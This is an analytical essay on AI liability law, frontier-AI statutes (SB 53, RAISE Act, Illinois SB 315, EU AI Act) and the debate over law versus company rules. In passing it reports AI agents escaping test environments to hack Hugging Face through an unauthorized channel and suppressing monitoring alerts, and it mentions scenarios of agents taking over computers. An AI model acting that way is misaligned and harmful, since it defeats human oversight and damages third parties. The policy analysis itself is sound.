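The states are trying to gain some of this knowledge. Bonta is adding experts to his office through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. These experts could help him propose a precise order, but OpenAI would still know far more about its own systems than they or the judge would.

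### Who intends a crime that an agent commits?

If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face, the obvious law to use would have been the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. California has a similar law.

Both laws were written for human hackers. Courts can hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job, and they treat the employee's intent as the company's. An AI agent is not an employee or any other kind of legal person, so a prosecutor can't simply treat the agent's goal as OpenAI's intent. The prosecutor would have to find a human who intended the break-in.

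The warning signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in June are evidence of carelessness, but they don't show that anyone wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly likely and deliberately avoided confirming it, but even that requires more than missing a warning.

A company whose agents choose their own targets is therefore harder to convict than one whose staff choose them, although it may be just as dangerous. Hugging Face would also have to prove intent if it sued under the federal act. California's unfairness and nuisance claims largely avoid this problem, but intent will matter if the state relies on computer-crime law to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful.

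Prosecutors may still try to use criminal law. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, accusing it of facilitating a mass shooting, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The attorney general, too, may need to show what particular people at the company knew.

### The government as a customer

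A government can put conditions on what it buys without waiting for an accident or a court ruling. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept national defense orders and fill them first. Whether the act could force an AI company to change a model or drop limits on how customers use it is an open question.

This question arose in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, and also to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work. Dario Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated his company as a danger to national security and the other treated its model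 as essential.

The Pentagon went ahead with the label, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Purchasing power worked much faster here than any of the lawsuits against OpenAI, but the government used it to loosen a developer's restrictions. Another administration could refuse to buy from companies that test dangerous models carelessly. Neither policy would need a new statute, so either could disappear after an election.

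### Does the fear of lawsuits prevent accidents?

Apart from purchasing rules, these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong. Their defenders reply that companies plan for liability in advance. In the earlier example, a developer that expects to pay for $2 billion of damage will spend $10 million on a secure test environment without a regulator requiring it. The developer also knows its own systems better than a regulator, so it may find a cheaper precaution.

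This argument is good when the company can pay for the loss and the victim can prove it. It gets weaker as either becomes less likely. If the developer thinks victims have a one in four chance of winning, its expected cost falls from $20 million to $5 million, and the $10 million precaution no longer looks worthwhile. Companies hold most of the evidence about their tests, so they may well expect to win often.

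The argument fails for the largest losses. Suppose a developer worth $852 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is about $8.5 billion. They would save money by refusing a $20 billion precaution, even though it would be well worth the price for everyone else. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this as the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article.

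Lawmakers often deal with such risks by making companies buy insurance, as they do with drivers, but that may not work for AI. The nonprofits cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nobody would collect on a policy if the disaster killed most of humanity, which some of the developers' own leaders think is possible.

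The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk, so that the company pays while it still has the money. The Hugging Face attack might be such a case. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's actual loss. If an attack cost its victim $10 million, the punitive award would normally stay below $100 million, far too little to reflect a trillion-dollar risk.

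All the general laws that California and the nonprofits are using were in force in July 2026, and OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but the laws did not prevent the attack. They may have prevented other incidents, which would have left no record, and the threat of lawsuits may be one reason OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards.

An injunction avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what a company can afford to pay. A court order to keep OpenAI's test systems off the internet would protect the public equally well against a $10 million accident and a $10 trillion one. But California could ask for such an order only because the agents had already escaped and, as far as anyone knows, had done damage that their victims could survive.

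## What do the new AI statutes require, and whom do they reach inside a company?

The states' lawsuits against OpenAI came after its products or agents had allegedly done harm. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that AI developers must follow before any harm occurs. Each of the three states requires a large developer to publish a plan for severe risks and follow it, and the EU directly requires developers to reduce such risks. But companies decide what to promise in most of these plans, and the states can impose only small fines for breaking them.

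### Four laws side by side

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, has the full text. The law covers frontier developers, defined as those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory owned by Alphabet or SpaceX would be large under this law.

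New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. She had complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes most of its wording from California's law. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026, does the same.

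The EU's AI Act regulates all general-purpose models and has stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the EU presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, but is reviewing that figure. A code of practice from July 2025 explains in detail how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

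| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for systemic-risk models |
| What they publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training data; safety documents go mainly to the Commission |
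| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same as New York | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, if the state agrees to the schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No separate regular report |
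| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | No; the code calls for outside evaluators in many cases |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; a new state office handles registration | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles registration | European Commission |
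| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws concern only "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. These laws don't cover a chatbot that gives one patient dangerous medical advice, though general law may.

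### A promise the company writes itself

Before SB 53, a safety framework was an internal policy that executives could ignore or rewrite. Now a large developer in California must "write, implement, comply with," and publish one. If it doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

The framework must cover ten subjects, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But the company chooses its own approach to each subject. The law sets no maximum level of risk and no test that every model must pass.

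A more cautious developer can take on greater legal risk than a less cautious one. Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will check every new model's ability to help make biological weapons. If it releases a model after only one team has finished, it has broken the law. A second developer that promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate can release its model without any.

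To discourage vague promises, New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them only to describe their approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider requiring more reports. These powers mostly concern information, so the office probably couldn't use them to set a maximum level of risk.

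From 2028, Illinois will require a large developer to hire an outside firm every year to check whether it has complied. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent requirement. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read these on its premises, without copying or taking notes. An audit would probably catch the first developer's missing test, but it would find less wrong at the second, whose promise is so weak that it is hard to break.

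Leaving the content to companies lets developers change a test when it becomes outdated, while a test in a statute would stay the same until the legislature acted. But it also means the public gets only the protection that each company chooses to promise.

The EU depends less on those promises. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including risks from development (RGPD, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). A provider that ignored a serious risk could break this rule whatever it had promised in its framework. But the code lets companies set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

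### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In 2023 Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped the pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

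Anthropic argued that a pause by one company does little good if the others continue developing. It said the least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence and the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. It replaced the pledge with regular reports on its models' risks and a published plan for improving safety.

SB 53 would not have prevented this change. A developer may weaken its framework for any reason, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification does not have to be convincing, and nobody outside the company has to approve it. Anthropic published its new policy with its reasons, which is about all that SB 53 requires.

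It is also unclear whether SB 53 ever covered the pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If only the compliance framework counts under the law, Anthropic could have broken its pledge without violating that document. California could argue that the older policy counts too, because the law defines a framework broadly as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

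If Anthropic had secretly abandoned the pledge and kept training without adequate safeguards while telling the public that it would pause, California could have sought a penalty under the law for a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. This would have been true even if the pledge appeared only in a voluntary policy. The law exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

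The 30-day period may leave a loophole. A developer might weaken a testing rule on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish its reasons on March 31. The state could argue that the old framework applies until the developer publishes the new one. The change would also be hard to hide, because the report the developer publishes with each new model has to summarize what it did to follow the framework.

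If Anthropic dropped the pledge mainly because of competition, a rule requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions would have removed that reason. SB 53 holds each company only to its own framework, so it gave Anthropic no assurance that its rivals would pause too.

### Directors, officers and staff

None of the three state laws imposes duties on individual directors or names an officer who must answer for safety. The company owes the duties and pays the fines. American financial law is stricter, because the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The state AI laws don't require any executive to sign a safety framework, and Illinois requires only the lead auditor to sign the audit report.

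A framework must describe the company's internal governance. If a developer promised in its framework that a board committee would review every release, it would have to keep that promise. The EU's code is stricter, requiring companies that sign it to assign responsibility for systemic risk throughout the company and to have a board committee or similar independent body oversee it.

California and Illinois also reach directors through their rules on employee reports. A large developer must give staff who work on severe risks a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must send monthly updates to an employee who files a report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Directors who have received a report can hardly say later that they didn't know of the danger, which could help stockholders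 who sue them for neglecting their duty of oversight.

These reports could also help a board that, like OpenAI's in 2023, doubts what its chief executive tells it. Staff would still need to trust that nobody could identify them.

The two states also forbid developers from punishing these employees for warning the authorities, a superior or a colleague with power to fix the problem. The employee must have good reason to believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee sues in California and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also recover legal fees there.

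The special protection covers only people whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, changes to the bill removed contractors from the protections. The new rules also do not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

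The final text of New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although earlier drafts had one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general whistleblower law still covers employees there. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but this will probably help staff in Europe more than those at a developer's headquarters in San Francisco.

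### Models used only inside the company

Many of the most dangerous moments may come before a release, when a model writes a company's code or takes part in its tests. The state laws cover some of this by requiring a framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

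The public can't see these summaries, because all three states exempt them from public records laws. A developer also doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it makes the model available to outsiders. When OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it could keep the model for internal use without having to publish a report.

The states' definition of a *critical safety incident*, which a developer must report, leaves a larger gap. It mostly covers incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury. According to the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

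SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. One category of reportable incident requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' unauthorized channel might count, but lawyers could argue over whether the hacking test was designed to provoke deception. In October, OpenAI reported that agents could suppress monitoring alerts, which may fit this category better because the company was using those agents for internal work.

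In Europe, a model used only internally can be exempt from the rules for general-purpose models unless it poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). That explanation concerns models that a company builds into a system it sells or puts into service. It is less clear whether the EU could regulate a model that never left a research laboratory in California.

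### Can a regulator stop training or a release?

None of the state laws lets an official order a developer to stop training a model or cancel its release. New York came closest with the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have banned a developer from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewritten law has no such ban.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs. This requirement resembles licensing, except that neither law expressly allows officials to refuse a statement because a model is unsafe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

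In the statement, a private developer must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. A listed developer must name only those who own at least 50 percent, so Anthropic may now have nobody to name unless the founders' special share counts as an ownership interest.

California's attorney general might still get a court order by suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law over a breach of SB 53. He would first have to prove a violation, which would be hard if the developer had followed its framework, even a weak one.

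The EU has the strongest power over releases. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also request safeguards if its evaluation of a model has raised serious concern about systemic risk. It may first negotiate with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores a request. Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission stop a training run.

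Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The promise covers training, but each company judges the risks by its own criteria.

### Thirteen minutes of revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, in about 13 minutes, and $3 million, the most New York or Illinois can seek for a repeated violation, in less than 40. It takes in $1,000, the daily penalty for failing to register, in less than a second.

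Earlier versions of the laws had higher penalties. California's maximum was $10 million, and New York's penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. OpenAI would earn the largest of these amounts, $30 million, in under seven hours.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year for intentional or negligent breaches. For a company with $40 billion in revenue that year, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is about 11 days' revenue and 1,200 times the maximum fine under SB 53. OpenAI's maximum in 2026 would be lower, because its 2025 revenue was much smaller. Alphabet, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, could face a fine of over $12 billion.

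An executive is more tempted to break a promise when keeping it is expensive. If a model would earn $1 billion in its first six months, delaying its release by about four and a half hours would cost the company as much as SB 53's maximum fine. A board may not lawfully choose to pay the fine instead of complying, but a fine this small gives an impatient executive little reason to worry about breaking a promise whose meaning is open to argument.

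The total could be higher if a court counted many violations. SB 53 has no rule for counting them, so a company that skipped a promised test on 20 models might face one fine or 20. A public ruling that a developer had lied about safety could also cost it more in lost customers and new lawsuits than the fine, so even a small penalty can matter, but only if the state finds the violation and is willing to sue.

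### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The caption of the state's suit against OpenAI lists only older laws.

An early accusation suggests why a case under SB 53 might be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group said OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards against misbehavior by such a model. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. A company that writes its own rule has an advantage in such a dispute, because it can claim to know what the rule was meant to require.

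Outsiders can't tell how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymous, combined information about those incidents. The attorney general must do the same for warnings from employees. These annual reports may show whether companies are using the system, but probably not which company had a problem.

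New York's law and the first duties under Illinois's law take effect in January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026, and does not seem to have announced any such fines.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes.

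An executive order can't cancel a state law. To do that, the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers an undue burden. Congress had not done so by July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law. He said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", according to the Daily Herald. The accord that Trump signed with six companies in September is voluntary, so it doesn't displace state law either.

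Opponents could argue in court that a state is regulating business beyond its borders. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the farms affected were in other states. New York's rewritten law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and MultiState thinks this limit may help the law survive a legal challenge.

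Developers could also argue that a state violates their right to free speech by making them publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument, finding that parts of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content were probably unconstitutional. A court might treat technical safety plans differently from opinions about hate speech, so the outcome is hard to predict.

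All three state laws let developers follow a federal incident-reporting system instead if it is at least as strict, and Illinois also requires that the federal system include independent audits. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. If a Pentagon contract required Anthropic to remove a safeguard that its framework promised, California might be unable to penalize the company for obeying the contract.

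If Congress or the courts overrode these laws completely, American developers could again treat their frameworks as internal policies. States might still sue them for deceiving the public about safety, unless Congress barred those claims too. The EU's rules would continue to apply to models they offer in Europe.

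## What are the arguments for relying on law, on company rules, or on both?

The state AI laws of 2025 and 2026 let developers write most of their own safety promises. Some critics want legislatures to write stricter rules. Others trust developers' knowledge more than officials', or want companies and governments to share the work. In September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of these developers, asked for binding rules.

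### The case for law

Leo Strine, the former chief justice of Delaware, compares business to a soccer game in which a poor referee leads even the cleanest players to commit fouls by the second half "just to survive". Leaders of an AI company who want to be careful face similar pressure, because customers and investors can move to a less careful rival, but a law can bind that rival too.

Strine doesn't expect investors to demand caution. The big funds press companies for quick returns, although the people whose savings they manage also suffer as consumers and taxpayers if AI does harm. He would start with strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can show that the company was careless. Courts could later excuse companies with reliable evidence that their AI was safer than human judgment alone.

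Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley came to distrust self-regulation after their dismissal of Sam Altman lasted only five days, and they argued that AI companies must not govern themselves. TIME reports that many people question why new and largely untested company structures are the main constraint on developers of advanced AI.

Company insiders can also undo their own rules. OpenAI dropped its profit cap when it needed new investors, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when competitors kept going. A legislature can repeal a law, but it has to act in public, and a company can't repeal a law alone.

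Law achieves little if officials leave the checking to the company. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing as proof that self-regulation fails under competition, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led the company to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. The case also shows the limits of law, because aircraft makers were already heavily regulated and the federal regulator had let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification.

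Lawmakers may also leave important terms undefined. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a proposed framework for frontier AI because several of its main duties depended on "severe risk", which the framework never defined. The institute notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. Strine adds that companies can spend heavily on lobbying to weaken a law before it passes.

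### A race between two companies

The argument about competition is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose companies A and B are each about to finish a new model. Either can release its model early or spend six more months on safety tests.

The market is worth $20 billion in profit. If both companies release at the same time, they get $10 billion each. If only one releases early, it gets $15 billion and the other gets $5 billion. Each early release also risks an accident that would turn the public against the whole industry, and this risk costs each company $2 billion on average.

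If only A releases early, A gets 15 − 2 = $13 billion and B gets 5 − 2 = $3 billion. If both release early, the risk doubles and each gets 10 − 4 = $6 billion.

| Profit in billions of dollars | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 13 |
| **A releases early** | A 13, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

If A expects B to wait, A can earn $10 billion by waiting or $13 billion by releasing early. If A expects B to release early, A can earn $3 billion by waiting or $6 billion by releasing early. A earns more by releasing early in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both release early and earn $6 billion each, although they would earn $10 billion each if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead even leaders who want to be careful to release early.

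Now suppose a law fines any company $4 billion for releasing a model before it finishes the tests. The fine is larger than the $3 billion a company gained by releasing early, whatever the other company did, so waiting becomes the better choice. Both companies wait and earn $10 billion. If officials caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than $6 billion. A fine of $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, would make almost no difference.

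The law works less well if company C operates in a country where the law doesn't apply. Suppose C releases early, which adds another $2 billion of accident risk for A and B and takes $2 billion in profit from each company that waits. A and B now gain $5 billion by releasing early, so the $4 billion fine no longer deters them.

A larger fine would make A and B wait. Each would then earn 10 − 2 − 2 = $6 billion, which is still better than the $4 billion each would earn if all three companies released early. But if C took $5 billion from each company that waited, A and B would each earn only $3 billion by obeying the law. They would be better off without the law, so they would have good reason to lobby against it.

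Lawmakers can put pressure on company C by barring it from selling untested models in their market, as long as C needs that market. But they can't easily protect the public from an accident in C's laboratory, because an AI agent that escapes from the laboratory can attack computers anywhere.

The dilemma also depends on how much leaders think an accident would hurt their own company. If each early release cost each company $6 billion instead of $2 billion, a company that released early alone would earn $9 billion (15 − 6), less than it would earn if both waited. If the other company released early, waiting would still lose less money than also releasing early, so neither company would need a law to make it wait. The attack on Hugging Face may have led some leaders to expect more harm to their own company from an accident, since OpenAI paused some of its work afterwards.

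Companies might also agree to wait. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to stop work when a model shows dangerous abilities, describes four versions, based respectively on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, and a legal duty. In the example, public pressure would be enough only if a bad reputation cost a company more than the $3 billion it gained by releasing early. An agreement could last longer if each company could see what the other was doing and expected that cheating would end the other's cooperation on the next model.

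### The case for company rules

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that regulation can't make companies bear the full cost of the harm they do. Some harm is also much cheaper to avoid than to repair. It's more efficient not to burn coal, for example, than to remove the pollution from the air. Similarly, it may be easier for a developer to keep a dangerous skill out of a model than for the police to catch everyone who misuses that skill.

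Developers can also act much faster than legislatures. A safety team can change a test the same afternoon it finds a problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

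Company rules can also be stricter than any law that is politically possible. No American law required Anthropic to limit access to Mythos Preview, and in its dispute with the Pentagon, the company kept restrictions that the government opposed.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball argues against a central AI regulator. He says officials would tend to defer to the developers they regulate, because the developers know more, and other industries would lobby the regulator too. Lawyers, for example, might seek a rule that a licensed lawyer must review an AI's legal advice, mainly to protect their income.

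Ball also doubts that a regulator could keep up. Many legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. The bureau that enforces American limits on chip exports has support from both parties, but Ball says it is short of funds and uses outdated computer systems.

These are good reasons to be careful about how a regulator works, but they don't show that companies can do without law. Ball himself wants a statute under which government-approved private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits. He also concedes that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes have hired capable experts.

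A company may know how to write a good rule but have no reason to follow it when rivals are ahead. Company A in the example might fully understand the danger and still release early. Structures that protect a cautious board can also drive away the investors and skilled staff a company needs. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a summary of research by Gad Weiss, warns that changing who controls a start-up in order to protect society will undermine that aim, particularly at companies less famous than OpenAI or Anthropic.

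### The case for both

Many people in this debate want a mixture of law and company rules. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls for both voluntary steps by companies and government action that binds them. Strine has doubts about self-restraint, but he still devotes much of his article to improving boards. He wants directors to see for themselves how their company makes money from AI, and to assign the dangers particular to their industry to a separate committee instead of the audit committee.

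The strongest argument for relying on both gives law and company rules different jobs. A statute could require every developer to test hacking skills on computers with no internet connection. It would struggle to list the right tests, because next year's models may have skills that no legislator has thought of. The developer's staff would have to choose the tests and decide quickly how to respond to a strange result. The law would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests altogether.

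The law professors Brett McDonnell and Alan Rozenshtein think law could also help careful companies compete. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024), they suggest rewarding companies whose structure protects safety, perhaps with lighter regulation or government contracts. But they say the evidence that such structures work is unsettled, and warn that they could give regulators "a false sense of security".

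Skeptics, including the legal scholars Levine Schnur and Ofir, think that hybrids of business and charity create only the appearance of control. *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, similarly argues that companies with profit incentives and nonprofit oversight have an incoherent structure, because their directors are supposed to restrain a business that depends on investors who want it to grow.

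According to the blog post, the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI would test whether companies like OpenAI can keep their public commitments. The judge had said there was "plenty of evidence" for Musk's fraud claims, and damages could have reached $134 billion. But the jury rejected the suit, which left that question open. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for delays, which is some evidence against the skeptics.

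The skeptics are more convincing about laws that mainly repeat a company's promises than about laws that set a minimum no company can lower. SB 53 already combines law with company rules, but a developer can weaken its own framework by publishing a reason.

### Companies ask for binding rules

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The company changed its position a year later, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

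On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", meaning rules that depend on what a model can do (Reuters, in The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). It wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. It also asked for mandatory evaluations of models before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

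OpenAI promised to support state laws until Congress acted, and endorsed four California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* notes that the company had previously lobbied against some of them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the moment called for "meaningful action over policy perfection".

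Anthropic had already asked for binding rules in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish regular reports on their overall risks and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them. In September its chief executive went further and called for slower progress.

Amodei gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of more AI, which could leave people unable to understand or control the results. The second is that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He calls this second reason a worry, and it is a guess about models that don't yet exist.

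He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Now researchers could use an extra year or two to learn how to make models safer. He doesn't want companies to stop training. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its models and training, much as its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
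- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Evaluators could help solve the problem of companies A and B by giving each better evidence that the other was waiting. An agreement to slow down is harder, since competitors who limit output together may break antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate.

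### Do the companies want protection from rivals?

The American Conservative argues that these proposals would create a cartel, because rich companies can afford to follow rules that new ones can't. Critics close to the White House have made the same charge. The basic economics is sound. An audit that costs $10 million a year is 0.025 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion, but 10 percent for a start-up that brings in $100 million.

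The charge that AI companies want rules to keep out competitors is weaker if small companies don't have to comply. Most of SB 53 doesn't apply to them. OpenAI says that national rules should cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and shouldn't restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Limits on the speed of progress could help smaller companies catch up, unless the limits applied to them as soon as they came close. Before the requests of 2026, Ball observed that technology companies had seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

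A company can also want regulation for honest reasons. In the example, A and B would each earn $4 billion more under an effective law than without one. Outsiders can therefore learn little about a company's motives from its request for regulation, and would learn more from its reaction to a bill with large fines.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should design the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public two months later.

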